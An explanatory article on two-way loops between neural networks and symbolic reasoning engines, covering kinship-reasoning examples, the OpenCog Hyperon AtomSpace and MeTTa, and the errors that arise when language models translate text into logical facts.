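# Two-way coupling between neural predictors and symbolic reasoning engines: gains and failure modes

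## What a two-way loop between a network and a reasoning engine is

Neurosymbolic artificial intelligence combines neural networks, which learn from examples, with symbolic reasoning, which applies explicit rules to explicit statements. In a two-way loop, the network writes statements into a database, a reasoning program derives further statements from them, and the derived statements return to the network, where they change its next output or its training. One pass through these steps is a turn. In many other neurosymbolic systems, information passes only one way, from the network to the reasoning program to the user.

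Feedback from the reasoning engine to the network takes extra computation and can carry errors back into the network. Whether the benefits justify these drawbacks depends on what the network and the engine can and can't do alone.

### The two parts

The network in such a system is a *neural predictor*, a trained network that maps an input to scored outputs. Given a photograph, it might output "dog" with a score of 0.93. A language model is a neural predictor that takes the opening of a text and scores every word that could come next. Training adjusts the network's numerical weights until its outputs fit a large set of examples, so nobody writes the mapping by hand. This is why a network handles misspellings and unusual phrasing, and also why its weights contain no explicit rules that a person could check.

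The reasoning program is a *symbolic engine*, which derives new statements from stored ones by explicit rules. Its statements have a fixed form, such as parent(Ann, Bob), which means that Ann is a parent of Bob. Here "parent" is a *typed relation*, because its definition, parent(person, person), fixes what kind of item may fill each place. The *store*, the database that the network and the engine share, can therefore reject parent(Ann, Tuesday), since Tuesday is not a person. The AtomSpace, a graph of typed items from the OpenCog project, is one such store. Type checking catches only some mistakes. For example, parent(Bob, Ann) passes the same check even though it reverses parent and child.

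A rule states what follows from what. The rule for grandparents is

grandparent(X, Z) ← parent(X, Y), parent(Y, Z)

and it reads from right to left: if X is a parent of Y, and Y is a parent of Z, then X is a grandparent of Z. X, Y and Z are variables that stand for any person, so one line covers every family. Logicians call a rule of this shape, with any number of conditions and a single conclusion, a Horn rule.

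A derivation starts from stored statements called its *premises*. The engine applies its rules to them, adds the conclusions, and applies the rules again to the enlarged set until a round yields nothing new. Suppose the store holds parent(Ann, Bob), parent(Bob, Cid) and parent(Cid, Dee), and a further rule makes the parent of a grandparent a great-grandparent. The first round yields grandparent(Ann, Cid) and grandparent(Bob, Dee). Only the second round can yield great-grandparent(Ann, Dee), because it needs a result from the first. The *closure* of the current premises is everything the engine can derive from them.

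### Where each part fails

A language model can read every sentence of a text correctly and still fail to connect them. Mohsenvand (2026), in *Attention at Absolute Zero*, gave an open model with 7 billion parameters plain statements such as "Maria Lopez is the mother of Tom Baker" and asked whether one person was an ancestor of another. With 1,000 statements in the input, the model's accuracy fell to 44%, which is no better than guessing on yes-or-no questions. A small added layer, built to join pairs of facts and trained on at most 16 statements at a time, answered every question correctly at that length. The layer took its reading of each sentence from the same language model, so that reading must have been good enough, and the model must have failed at chaining the facts together.

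Natural stories are harder. On *CLUTRR* (2019), a benchmark that tests whether a reader can infer how two people in a short family story are related, the same model got 33.3% right, and the best frontier reasoning model in Mohsenvand's comparison got 73.2%. The newest models may score higher, since published results lag behind them. But 73.2% is still low for a task where a table of kinship rules can answer almost all the questions once the facts have been extracted.

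Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026) point out in *CPUNeSy* that a written-out chain of reasoning can look coherent and still skip a step it needs. Errors also accumulate over a long chain. If each step is right 95% of the time and the errors are independent, a chain of ten steps is right about 60% of the time. D'Avila Garcez (2025) argues in *Neurosymbolic AI* that symbolic rules remove this build-up, because a rule applies in the same way at the hundredth step as at the first, and to any number of objects. That seems right for errors in the steps, but the premises in these systems still come from a network, and their errors can still build up because a long derivation may rest on many premises.

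The engine derives conclusions exactly, but only from what it has. If a story makes Bob Ann's nephew and the network writes parent(Ann, Bob), the engine will validly derive a grandchild, and the result will be false. Li and colleagues point out that such an answer is just as convincing as one from a hallucinated chain of reasoning, and perhaps more so, since it comes with a proof. If the network misses a fact, the engine cannot use it.

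The rules can also cause problems. Towell and Shavlik (1994), in *Knowledge-Based Artificial Neural Networks*, listed common complaints about hand-written rule sets: on most real tasks they are neither complete nor correct, thousands of interacting rules can be intolerably slow, and the effects of changing one rule are hard to predict. Even for kinship, Mohsenvand found nine short CLUTRR stories in which the benchmark's own rules derive two different relations for the same question.

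### One turn on a family story

Consider this story. *Ann drove Bob to the station and told him, as only a mother would, to button his coat. Bob was uneasy about leaving Cid, who had never spent a night without his father. A neighbour's boy, Max, was staying in the house as well. That evening Ann read to her grandson.*

The network reads the first two sentences and writes parent(Ann, Bob) to the store with a score of 0.9 and parent(Bob, Cid) with a score of 0.8. Neither sentence states the parent relation outright, so scores below 1 are reasonable.

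The engine then looks for premises that fit the grandparent rule. With Ann as X, Bob as Y and Cid as Z, both conditions match, so it adds grandparent(Ann, Cid). (CLUTRR's rule table, which *Differentiable Reasoning over Long Stories* (2022) reproduces, also contains this rule, once from the grandparent's side and once from the grandchild's.) If the two readings are independent, the new relation gets 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, so it is less certain than either premise even though the engine made no mistake. Independence is a strong assumption here, since one mistake about who Bob is would spoil both readings.

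A program then turns the result, grandparent(Ann, Cid), into a line of text, "Ann is probably Cid's grandparent", and feeds it back into the network's input before the last sentence. The network has to determine whether "her grandson" means Cid or Max, and the added line favours Cid. The relation doesn't specify Cid's sex, so the network still has to infer that he is a boy from the word "his" in the story.

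A current language model would very likely resolve this story without help. A loop is meant for stories where the two parent statements are hundreds of pages apart, or where one came from a conversation last month, so the network never has both in its input at once.

The same example also shows the risk of double counting, which a one-way design does not have. Suppose the network settles on Cid and then writes "Cid is Ann's grandson" into the store as a new observation. The rules do not prevent this, and the store now appears to hold two pieces of evidence for one relation, even though the second exists only because of the first.

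### Pipeline, loop and tool call

A *one-way pipeline* has a write path, which carries the network's output into the store, but no return path. *Coupling Large Language Models with Logic Programming for Robust and General Reasoning* (2023) uses one for the CLUTRR stories. A language model turns a story into facts of the form relation("Person", "Person") in response to one prompt and extracts each person's gender in response to a second. A logic program then works out the answer from this output.

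The engine's conclusions depend on small conventions in that prompt, such as argument order and relation names. In the prompt's worked example, father("Verdie", "Henry") means that Henry is Verdie's father, the reverse of the order in parent(Ann, Bob) above. Both arguments are people, so a type check would accept either order, and an engine using the wrong one would label grandparents as grandchildren. The example also uses the relation "sister", while the prompt's list of twenty sample relations includes "sibling" but not "sister". A rule about siblings will not fire on a sister unless another rule connects the two relations.

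A *two-way loop* has both paths, one from the network to the engine and one back. To tell it from a pipeline, one can check whether cutting the network off from the engine's results could change anything the network later produces. This could change the reading of "her grandson" in the family story, but it could change nothing in a pipeline.

In a *plain tool call*, a language model might send a search request, receive a paragraph about Ann's family, and carry on writing. Although information goes both ways, this isn't a loop with a reasoning engine, because the paragraph is ordinary text, no typed relation enters a store, and no engine derives anything. *A survey of neurosymbolic artificial intelligence* (Mättas, Järv and Tammet), which covers work from 2020 to mid-2026, draws the same boundary. It counts a system as neurosymbolic only if the system has an explicit symbolic representation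 with defined operations, and those operations constrain, check or otherwise take part in the network's training or inference. It excludes retrieval and tool calls unless the network emits something typed or executable, such as a logical query, and an explicit operator runs or checks it.

Whether a tool call is also a loop depends on where the tool's output goes. A language model that hands a set of parent relations to a logic interpreter is making a tool call in the engineer's sense, and it meets the survey's two conditions. The system is a pipeline if the interpreter's output is the final answer, but it has a return path if the model takes that output as input and continues from it.

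An engine can pass information to a network in several ways. A statement it derives can become part of the network's input, as in the story of Ann and Cid. The engine can also send a repair message, for instance that the proposed relations would make Bob his own grandfather, and the network then revises its proposal. It can call a network during a derivation when a rule needs a relation that only a network can compute, such as whether two photographs show the same person. Finally, the engine's conclusion can serve as a training signal. If the derived answer is wrong, the error is used to adjust the weights of the network that supplied the premises.

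### Ancestors and present definitions

The idea of moving knowledge both ways between rules and networks is over thirty years old. KBANN, which Towell and Shavlik described in 1994, compiled rules into a network, with a unit for each conclusion and weighted connections for its conditions, so that the untrained network classified examples exactly as the rules did. Training then corrected the rules' mistakes, and on two problems from molecular biology the result generalised better than methods that learned from examples alone. The rules could not contain variables or cycles. CILP, which Garcez and Zaverucha presented in *The connectionist inductive learning and logic programming system* (1999), gives each rule its own hidden neuron and can also take cyclic rules, as *Deep Learning with Logical Constraints* (2022) notes. A neuron for "Ann is Cid's grandparent" would receive weight W from each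 of its two conditions and have a threshold of 1.5W, so it would switch on only when both conditions hold. When the outputs are wired back to the inputs, the network settles on the closure for a suitable class of rule sets. CILP's designers described a cycle of inserting rules, training on examples, deducing, extracting revised rules, having an expert check them, and starting again. In *Applying the Connectionist Inductive Learning and Logic Programming System*, D'Avila Garcez, Zaverucha and da Silva tried CILP on fault diagnosis in a simplified power plant, where it got 97% of 162 test patterns with missing alarms right. They left rule extraction in that application to future work, so the experiment ran only part of the cycle.

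The word "bidirectional" covers both systems that translate one representation into another, as KBANN and CILP do, and systems in which two running parts exchange results. Schmid's *Hybridization Beyond Modularity* classifies KBANN as bidirectional because rules can become a network and a network can become rules. Its taxonomy deliberately excludes designs made of separate interacting modules, which include most of today's loops. D'Avila Garcez still defines the whole field by the translation cycle, in an essay that also discusses hybrid systems in which, for example, a proof assistant checks a language model's outputs.

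Other definitions ignore direction. In *Defining neurosymbolic AI*, De Smet and De Raedt (2025) describe the field as an "alphabet soup" of systems with no generally accepted formal definition, and they propose one. They define a neurosymbolic model as a logic combined with a belief function, which gives a weight to every possible state of the world. Inference multiplies each state's weight by a logical value and adds up the products. In the simplest case, the logical value is 1 if the formula in question holds in that state and 0 if it doesn't. The family story has four possible states, depending on which of the two parent relations are true. Only one state satisfies both conditions of the grandparent rule, and its weight is 0.72 if the relations are independent. The definition covers a wide range of systems and can fit both a pipeline and a loop, because it specifies what the engine computes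 but not where the result goes.

The interface codes of Mättas and colleagues are more useful for distinguishing pipelines from loops. They assign one code to "hybrid bidirectional" loops, in which neural and symbolic modules repeatedly exchange artifacts, feedback or repairs, and other codes to engines that call networks and to rules that shape a network's training. Their table of performance results has 50 measured entries for rules that shape training and nine for bidirectional loops, with some papers counted in more than one row. Mättas and colleagues rate loops and engines that call networks among the best-supported designs for reasoning and planning, but also as the designs with the highest overhead.

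## The shared store: the AtomSpace from OpenCog to Hyperon

The store in the family story held only two facts and their scores, which a spreadsheet could have done. A loop that runs for months needs a more capable store. If the network reads a letter in which a neighbour claims that Ann is Bob's aunt, the store should record the claim without treating it as a fact. It should also record which two premises grandparent(Ann, Cid) was derived from, so that a program can withdraw the conclusion if either turns out to be wrong. If the system is to revise its rules as well as its facts, the store must also hold the rules.

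The AtomSpace meets these needs with one kind of structure, which Goertzel, Bogdanov and colleagues (2023), in *OpenCog Hyperon*, call a *metagraph*. In an ordinary graph, a link joins two nodes. In a metagraph, a link can join any number of items, and those items can themselves be links. OpenCog uses the word *Atom* for nodes and links alike. Written out, a link is a pair of brackets around the items it joins:

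```
(parent Ann Bob)
(score (parent Ann Bob) 0.9)
(source (parent Ann Bob) sentence-1)
(rests-on (grandparent Ann Cid) (parent Ann Bob) (parent Bob Cid))
(claims Neighbour (aunt Ann Bob))
```

The second line attaches a truth value to the first. Probabilistic Logic Networks, OpenCog's system for uncertain reasoning, has formulas for combining truth values. The third and fourth lines record provenance. The builder chooses the names "score", "source" and "rests-on". The last line holds the neighbour's claim inside a larger statement. A search for aunts compares its pattern with whole entries, so it does not return this claim as a fact.

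*Reflective Metagraph Rewriting as a Foundation for an AGI "Language of Thought"* (Goertzel, 2021) outlines a design in which the AtomSpace stores a repeated part only once, so every entry about (parent Ann Bob) points to the same Atom. A program that finds this statement can then find its score and its source. But the statement alone doesn't show how many times the network has asserted it. The AtomSpace can store the source of each assertion, but someone has to record it. If the network writes (parent Ann Bob) again a month later, only the source entries can show whether the second assertion came from a new sentence or from the system's own earlier output.

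### A rule stored as data

Hyperon, the current version of OpenCog, comes with a programming language called MeTTa. A MeTTa program is a set of Atoms in the AtomSpace, so facts, types and rules all have the same form. In the syntax that Goertzel and colleagues use, the family story looks like this:

```
(: Person Type)
(: Fact Type)
(: Ann Person)
(: Bob Person)
(: Cid Person)
(: parent (-> Person Person Fact))

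(parent Ann Bob)
(parent Bob Cid)

(= (grandparent-of $z)
   (match &self (, (parent $x $y) (parent $y $z)) $x))

! (grandparent-of Cid)
```

A colon assigns a type, and the arrow says that "parent" takes two persons and gives a fact. Words with a dollar sign are variables. The equation allows the interpreter, the program that runs MeTTa, to replace the left side with the right side. `match` searches a store, and `&self` is the AtomSpace that holds the program. The comma asks for two patterns at once, with the same value for $y in both, and the final $x is what the search should return. Every line except the last simply goes into the store. The exclamation mark tells the interpreter to evaluate the last line immediately, which takes four steps:

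1. The interpreter looks for an equation whose left side fits (grandparent-of Cid). It finds the stored rule and sets $z to Cid.
2. It replaces the expression with the rule's right side, which now asks for (parent $x $y) and (parent $y Cid).
3. The first pattern fits both parent facts. With Ann and Bob, the second pattern becomes (parent Bob Cid), which is in the store. With Bob and Cid, it becomes (parent Cid Cid), which is not, so the interpreter drops that branch.
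4. The search returns Ann. No equation rewrites "Ann" into anything else, so the interpreter stops there.

In steps 1 and 3, the interpreter finds variable values that make two expressions identical, which is called *unification*. To keep the answer in the store, the program has to call a function that adds Atoms, because the interpreter does not save it automatically.

Type checking gives the store limited protection against ill-typed facts. In Goertzel's outline, the interpreter checks types while it evaluates and matches expressions. A plain fact goes into the store without evaluation, so a developer who wants to reject an ill-typed fact such as (parent Ann Tuesday) on entry has to add that check.

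The grandparent rule is now an entry like any other, so a program can look it up, compare it with other rules or replace it. Goertzel and colleagues wanted this because the rest of the system cannot reason about a rule written in Python. But storing rules this way also makes mistakes on the write path more serious. If a network wrote (= (grandparent-of Cid) Max), the next evaluation would return both Ann and Max, and the interpreter would report no conflict, since MeTTa allows an expression to have several values. A stray variable could do more damage. If the network writes (parent Bob $someone) to record that Bob is somebody's father, unification works on the stored variable too, so the entry will match a question about any child.

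`match` runs code written outside MeTTa. An Atom that wraps outside code or data is a *grounded Atom*, and it can hold anything from a number to a neural network built with the PyTorch library. A rule could therefore include a condition such as `(same-person photo-1 photo-2)`, which the interpreter would evaluate by running an image network.

The interpreter can run such a network but can't reason about what is inside it. Adam Vandervorst, who wrote a formal version of MeTTa, points out that a program can look up how many arguments a MeTTa definition takes, but somebody has to record that separately for a grounded function. Vandervorst also describes a developer who used the comma to mean a pair, and whose code broke when the team changed `match` so that a comma meant a combined query. Every program that shares a store and every network that writes to it have to agree on such conventions.

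### From Webmind to Hyperon

The AtomSpace is much older than MeTTa. Ben Goertzel, the researcher behind this line of systems, began in the late 1990s with Webmind, which was meant to run on the internet as a large population of software agents. Webmind had no central store, and each agent performed its own mix of functions. According to Goertzel, the technology of the time could not support this design.

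*The General Theory of General Intelligence* (2021) dates Webmind's successor, the Novamente Cognition Engine, to 2001–2008. Novamente kept its knowledge in a central AtomSpace. Instead of looping through agents that each performed several functions, as Webmind had, it looped through the functions, such as reasoning or pattern mining, and applied each to the nodes and links in the store. Goertzel attributes the change to hardware and thinks a massively parallel computer such as the Connection Machine would have suited Webmind. Ordinary computers, which separate memory from processor, favour one large store with a few programs working on it.

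In 2008 the team released large parts of Novamente as open source under the name OpenCog. Contributor Linas Vepstas wrote a pattern matcher for it, which began as a search tool and grew into a programming system. Alexey Potapov and Vitaly Bogdanov later connected OpenCog to the deep-learning library Torch so that symbolic and neural processes could work together. The connection worked but was inefficient, because OpenCog ran far more slowly than neural-network software, especially software on graphics processors. In any two-way loop, a fast network is of little benefit if it has to wait for a slow engine at every turn.

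By about 2020 several developers wanted to rebuild the system almost from scratch, which led to Hyperon. Its pattern matcher is simpler, because the programming logic that had accumulated in the old one moved to a new language, MeTTa. Goertzel had long thought that serious researchers should resist inventing languages, since those who did found thirty years later that they had spent their careers on language design. The argument for making an exception was that the team had already built prototypes and knew what the language had to express.

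All these systems have modest records. According to *The General Theory of General Intelligence*, each was used in some practical applications, but the experiments toward general intelligence were meant more to build understanding than to produce impressive results.

### Why not an existing database

The Hyperon team considered existing graph and vector databases. In Goertzel and colleagues, Potapov gives two reasons for building something new. First, an ordinary graph database can encode a link between links only by adding an extra node that stands for the inner link. Every search then has to treat these extra nodes specially, and the database's indexes are not designed for them. Second, Hyperon needed unification with variables in both the query and the stored entries, which Potapov says no existing query engine supported. A vector database is even further from supporting this. It returns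 the items whose numerical codes are closest to the query's code, which is useful for finding similar sentences, but it cannot require that the child in one fact be the parent in another.

The first reason seems sound, although it concerns speed and convenience more than what is possible. The second is less clear-cut, because Prolog, a logic programming language from the 1970s, has always unified variables on both sides. Potapov instead objects that Prolog commits the user to a single style of reasoning and that its extensions, such as the probabilistic version, don't work together. PeTTa, one of the MeTTa interpreters that the Hyperon project lists on its forum, now runs on Prolog. So the case for the AtomSpace rests less on unification than on having facts, rules and programs of many kinds in one place.

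The Distributed AtomSpace, a version for collections too large for one machine, keeps its data in two existing databases, MongoDB and Redis. MongoDB handles searches by name, Redis finds the links that point to a given node, and a layer above them sends each request to the right one. The developers tested a prototype on five servers with 300 million Atoms and called the response times for typical queries "encouraging". This was a real test of capacity, but without the actual times, readers can't judge whether the store would keep up with a language model that queries it several times per sentence.

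MORK is a newer engine that keeps the store in a computer's working memory. *Overview*, a page of MORK's wiki, describes it as a parallel engine for rewriting metagraphs, built on PathMap, a structure that stores paths with values. Statements that begin alike share the start of a path. For example, (parent Ann Bob) and (parent Ann Eve) share the path through "parent" and "Ann" and then split, so a search for Ann's children follows that path and reads the names at the ends. A search for Cid's parents is harder because the unknown name comes first. A plain tree of this kind would have to look under every parent, unless it also kept the statements in a second order.

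MORK exists as code, but its speed is harder to judge. The project's page, *A blazing fast hypergraph processing kernel for Hyperon*, describes the "potential" to make important uses thousands to millions of times faster. In the ASI Alliance's announcement of Hyperon's first alpha release, Goertzel calls the new AtomSpace "extremely fast and scalable" but adds that work remains. Such a large speed-up depends heavily on the task and on how slow the old version was. If it comes from removing a bottleneck in OpenCog, MORK could be a million times faster than its predecessor and still slower than an ordinary database on the same query.

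### Attaching a network from outside

The simpler way to connect a network is to leave it unchanged and put a translator in front of it. Hyperon allows several kinds of store, called Spaces, which all answer the same kind of query. In a *Neural Space*, a network supplies the answer. For the query (parent $who Cid), the translator might prompt a language model with "Who is Cid's parent?" and turn the reply "Bob" into (parent Bob Cid). Other versions could translate the query into activations inside the network instead of words. A single Hyperon system could have several Neural Spaces, which Goertzel and colleagues call neural lobes, for different networks and purposes.

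The engine can then use a language model without any change to its rules, because a query to the model looks the same as a query to the AtomSpace. But the AtomSpace returns something that a network or an engine has stored, along with any provenance it has, while a language model generates its answer when queried. The model may answer the same query differently the next time, and it may name a parent for someone who does not appear in any story. Unless the translator marks the model's results as guesses, a derivation can mix them with stored facts and leave no way to tell them apart.

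Goertzel and colleagues describe the Neural Space as something the interface makes possible, but report no test of it. MeTTa-Motto, a library on the project's component list, takes a more ordinary approach and is in use. It lets a MeTTa program compose prompts, call language models and chain the calls together.

Goertzel also suggests attaching a network's vectors to individual Atoms. A query could then accept any stored statement whose vector is within a set distance of its own. This might let the rule about siblings fire on a sister. But words such as "mother" and "daughter" appear in similar contexts and may have similar vectors, so a loose threshold could swap parent and child. Goertzel's 2021 outline presents such matching as a possible addition to the language, without an implementation or results.

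### Keeping the network in the store

A more ambitious approach is to put the network itself into the AtomSpace. Mindplex's *ELI5* (2025) quotes the Hyperon whitepaper that Goertzel released in late 2025 as promising that even neural components will be "first-class citizens in a shared knowledge metagraph". QuantiMORK is the component meant to do this. According to Knowt's *Hyperon AGI and ASI Whitepaper Study Notes*, an anonymous summary of the whitepaper, QuantiMORK encodes tensors (the arrays of numbers that hold a network's weights and activations) in the same PathMap structure that MORK uses for statements.

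Because neural and symbolic steps work on the same memory, they should avoid the delay of moving data between two systems. In the DL News interview *SingularityNET CEO on the ASI Alliance and the future of decentralised AGI*, Goertzel says that Hyperon as a whole lets systems "share intermediate cognitive state, not just pass API calls around".

There are two reasons for doubt. First, neural networks are fast largely because graphics processors multiply big, regular blocks of numbers, and a structure made for shared paths has to preserve that regularity or lose the speed. The Torch experiment had already shown how much a slow symbolic side can delay the whole system. Second, a common format does not give the numbers a meaning. If weight 48,113 of a network becomes an Atom, the engine can read its value, but the value alone doesn't establish whether that weight has anything to do with parents.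 Somebody still has to find out which patterns of activation stand for which relations, and storing the weights in the AtomSpace doesn't make that easier.

Of Hyperon's main parts, QuantiMORK has the least certain status. The whitepaper describes it, but the Hyperon forum's list of components omits it while including MORK and the Distributed AtomSpace. Two summaries of the whitepaper, Knowt's notes and MEXC's *SingularityNET Reveals Unified Framework for AGI With Hyperon and PRIMUS* (2025), give no measurements of it. For now, it is best treated as a proposal.

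### Learning by prediction on both sides

A network inside the store would also need a way to learn there. The usual method, backpropagation, computes an error at the network's output and passes it back through every layer. *Predictive coding* is a more local method in which each layer predicts another layer's activity, and the prediction error adjusts nearby connections. The network could then, in principle, learn while in use, without a separate training phase.

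In *ActPC-Geom*, Goertzel (2025) proposes using predictive coding on both sides of a hybrid system. One side is a continuous network, which may resemble a transformer, the design behind today's language models. The other is a symbolic network called ActPC-Chem, an "algorithmic chemistry" in which small rewrite rules act on one another and produce new rules, much as molecules react. Both sides would learn from prediction errors, which would adjust the weights of the continuous network and guide which rules develop in the symbolic one.

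The "Geom" part concerns how to measure an error. A common measure, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, compares two probability distributions item by item:

KL(P, Q) = Σ P(x) log(P(x)/Q(x))

Here P is the correct distribution, Q is the prediction, and the sum runs over all possible answers x. Suppose the correct answer is "grandmother". Two predictions each give it a probability of 0.7, but one puts the remaining 0.3 on "great-aunt" and the other puts it on "Tuesday". The KL divergence is log(1/0.7), about 0.36, for both, although "great-aunt" is a much more sensible mistake. Goertzel prefers the Wasserstein distance, which is the least work needed to move the misplaced probability to the correct answer, where work is the probability moved times the distance. If "great-aunt" is at distance 1 from "grandmother" and "Tuesday" is at distance 10, the errors are 0.3 and 3. This measure depends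 on somebody choosing good distances, or on the system learning them.

The same geometry is supposed to determine how the weights change. Each update requires the inverse of a large operator, a kind of Laplacian, which takes too much computation to calculate directly at scale. Goertzel suggests training additional networks to approximate the inverse, with a compressed form of the operator as their target. Errors in either the compression or the approximation could then change the weights in the wrong direction.

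The proposal adds a lattice and a vector code so that the two sides can share concepts. The lattice orders concepts by their attributes, so that "grandmother" sits below both "grandparent" and "woman". The code turns concepts into very long vectors (hypervectors), with operations that combine parts into wholes. For example, one vector could stand for the statement that Ann is Cid's grandparent, and another operation could recover Ann from it. Goertzel argues that this would lead directly to effective reasoning about combinations of concepts. In the abstract, he calls the approach "novel, speculative" and reports no experiment. A small but useful first test would be to train the same network on the same data with each error measure, before adding the lattice, the hypervectors or any symbolic rules.

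### The case for one store

OpenCog combines so many methods to achieve *cognitive synergy*, an idea that Goertzel and colleagues trace to human memory. They propose that when the brain gets stuck on a problem in one kind of memory, it translates the problem into another kind and applies a different way of learning to it. In a loop that reasons about families, the engine might fail to find Cid's maternal grandparents because the store has nothing about Cid's mother. An image network that shared the store could detect exactly which fact was missing, find a woman who appears beside Cid in many photographs, and propose her as a candidate. The engine could then check the proposal against known dates and relationships.

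*Toward a Formal Model of Cognitive Synergy* (2017) tries to define cognitive synergy precisely. It starts from a bare agent that receives perceptions and rewards and issues actions, then adds structure step by step until it reaches PrimeAGI, a cognitive design for the OpenCog platform. Goertzel also made an engineering argument in 2020. He believes that logical reasoning, evolutionary search and the allocation of attention, though they look very different, all reduce at least approximately to *folding* a metagraph into a result and *unfolding* one from a starting point. If he is right, making these two operations faster would speed up all of these methods.

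PRIMUS, the cognitive architecture in the late-2025 whitepaper, is the current plan for putting synergy into practice. According to Knowt's notes, one process pursues goals while another runs in the background, looking for patterns and refining what the store holds. Both read and write the same AtomSpace, so a pattern the background process finds can later help with a goal. The notes mention pilots in games, robotics, bioinformatics and mathematics but give no results.

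A shared format saves work. If six methods each exchange results with the other five, direct translation takes 30 one-way translators. A common format takes 12, one in and one out for each method. Any common format gives the same saving, including plain English, which language models now read and write well. The case for the AtomSpace therefore depends on whether typed relations lose less in translation than English does, and whether the difference is worth the effort of agreeing on types and conventions. An ablation could test this by running the same methods once through a shared AtomSpace and once through text messages. Goertzel and colleagues argue for synergy from theory and from the human brain, but report no such comparison.

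The approach looks most vulnerable in language. Novamente's limited practical uses were mainly in language processing and signal analysis, and the project worked for years on learning language through explicit structures. Language models, which have no typed store, then overtook that work on almost every language task. A critic can conclude that a large enough predictor learns whatever structure it needs, and that the effort spent on representations should have gone into data and computing power.

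Goertzel and colleagues accept part of this. They write that language models have shown how much scale can do. Potapov says Hyperon's two main challenges are to scale its metagraphs to at least the amount of information that language models process and to avoid the brittleness of hand-made rules. Goertzel never planned to enter all knowledge by hand, which already seemed absurd to him around 1980. In 2023, he and his colleagues replied that language models generalise only slightly beyond their training data and seem broad because those data cover so much of human life. They also found that year's models weak at systematic multi-step reasoning. Later models are much better at it, so this part of the reply is now weaker.

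In the rest of the reply, Potapov describes two ways to divide the work between Hyperon and language models. Hyperon could serve a language model as an outside memory that the model can query and rewrite, or language models could be specialised modules controlled by explicit knowledge and reasoning. The Hyperon team is more interested in the second, which is harder to defend because it requires the symbolic side to decide what to do next better than the language model would. The first requires much less of the symbolic side. In the AtomSpace, a single query can find where the fact that Ann is Bob's mother came from, or correct it. A language model's weights don't show where it learned that fact, and nobody can easily correct that one fact in them. The AtomSpace would have this advantage even if language models reasoned well. Potapov doubts, though, that adding a knowledge graph and a reasoning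 system to existing language models would be enough for human-level AI.

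## Writing a network's predictions into the store

The AtomSpace can record a fact's source and let a program correct the fact later, but the fact can still be false when it is written. In a two-way loop, most facts come from a network through a write path with six steps. First, a builder chooses the vocabulary of relations. The network then extracts candidate relations from a text. A program matches the names in them to items already in the store, checks their types, and attaches a score and a source. Finally, an *admission gate* admits each candidate, holds it for review, or rejects it. Each step lets some errors through, and later steps often can't catch them.

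### Choosing the vocabulary

A network can write only what the vocabulary can express. The survey *Natural Language to First-Order Logic LLM-based Autoformalization* (Brunello, Curaba and colleagues, 2026) shows this with the sentence "Every student passed some exam". One vocabulary has a relation, passed(student, exam), while another has only a property, passed-some-exam(student). Both allow a correct translation, but a store that has only the property can't record which exam a student passed, so no rule about the chemistry exam will ever fire. Type checks and source checks don't reveal the problem, because every entry is well typed and true.

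Each relation also needs a written meaning, because the engine does not interpret names. If the rules used r17 in place of parent, the engine would draw the same conclusions from r17(Ann, Bob) as from parent(Ann, Bob). The survey finds that most translation systems output a formula and leave these meanings implicit. It finds no work that scores vocabulary quality directly. Researchers instead treat a correct formula as a sign that the vocabulary was adequate, but that test would miss the exam problem until somebody asked about chemistry.

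### Extracting relations from text

Language models translate single sentences into logic fairly well when they are given the vocabulary. Brunello, Geatti and colleagues (*Do LLMs Really Struggle at NL-FOL Translation?*, 2025) gave four models a list of symbols with their meanings and had them translate sentences into first-order logic, which adds "every", "some", "not" and "or" to relations such as parent(Ann, Bob). A solver checked whether each formula was logically equivalent to a reference formula. The models matched the reference on 84% to 94% of 159 textbook exercises and on 72% to 80% of 1,565 sentences from FOLIO, a benchmark of short texts that experts translated into logic.

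Some of the mismatches came from errors in the benchmark. In *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS*, Brunello, Curaba and colleagues (2026) manually checked 275 entries from FOLIO and 100 from MALLS, a dataset generated by GPT-4. About 42% of the reference formulas in each were wrong. With corrected entries, the score of the open model Gemma 4 31B rose from 50.9% to 74.2% on FOLIO and from 66% to 86% on MALLS. Fairer marking explains only part of this rise, because the model also received a corrected vocabulary.

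Some of these FOLIO entries are stories of about six sentences, and a story counts as correct only if every sentence is correct. Scoring whole stories is more relevant to a loop than scoring single sentences, since a derivation may draw on several sentences. If 80% of sentences were correct and errors were independent, only 26% of six-sentence stories would be fully correct.

Most of the wrong formulas were well formed. Only 29 of the 117 wrong FOLIO entries broke the rules of syntax, and only 3 of the 42 in MALLS, so a parser would have let the rest through. The MALLS annotation guidelines, for example, accept this translation of "A turtle has a shell and can swim":

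∃x (Turtle(x) → Shell(x) ∧ CanSwim(x))

The formula means that there is something which, if it is a turtle, has a shell and can swim. Anything that is not a turtle, such as a teapot, makes it true. An engine that stored this formula could not derive anything about a particular turtle from it.

Having to write in a formal language can also make a model worse at the task itself. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Excel in Complex Logical Reasoning with Formal Language?*, compared plain text with Python code and two solver languages on 66 sets of problems. Most models answered more accurately in plain text, and the gap was largest on hard problems. On the CLUTRR family stories, GPT-4o also did better in plain text. These scores count final answers, so they don't separate mistranslations from programs that failed to run. The models in all three studies are much weaker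 than current ones, which probably translate better.

### Matching names to existing items

Suppose the network later processes a letter that mentions "Bob at the station, who has a little girl, Eve". This Bob is the stationmaster, but the matching program identifies him as Ann's son. The store now holds parent(Bob, Eve), and the engine derives grandparent(Ann, Eve). The conclusion is false even though the types are correct, the letter supports parent(Bob, Eve), and the derivation is valid.

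The program can also make the opposite mistake and enter "Robert" as a new person when he is Ann's son Bob. The engine then misses true conclusions about him, whereas merging two people leads it to false ones. A merge is harder to undo, because the store no longer shows which Bob an entry was about unless each entry keeps its original wording and source.

Relations can split in the same way. If a text says "student" in one sentence and "pupil" in the next, a model may write two unrelated symbols, and a rule about students will then not apply to the pupil. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs Stable Formal Logic Translators in Logical Reasoning*, call this *symbol drift*. They made at most two small changes to each problem without changing its meaning, and had GPT-4 translate it for a solver. Accuracy fell by about 27 percentage points on average when they replaced names with pronouns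 or indirect descriptions, 22 when they used synonyms, 13 when they changed a word's part of speech, and 11 when they rearranged the sentence.

They then built SoLT, a set of benchmarks with more thorough rewording. On the FOLIO problems, accuracy fell from 73.8% to 44.2% for GPT-4 and from 72.5% to 22.1% for the open model DeepSeek-V3. On most of the benchmarks, GPT-4's formulas still parsed and ran about as often as before, so few of the new mistakes caused solver errors. Telling the models, with examples, to use one symbol per concept made no significant difference.

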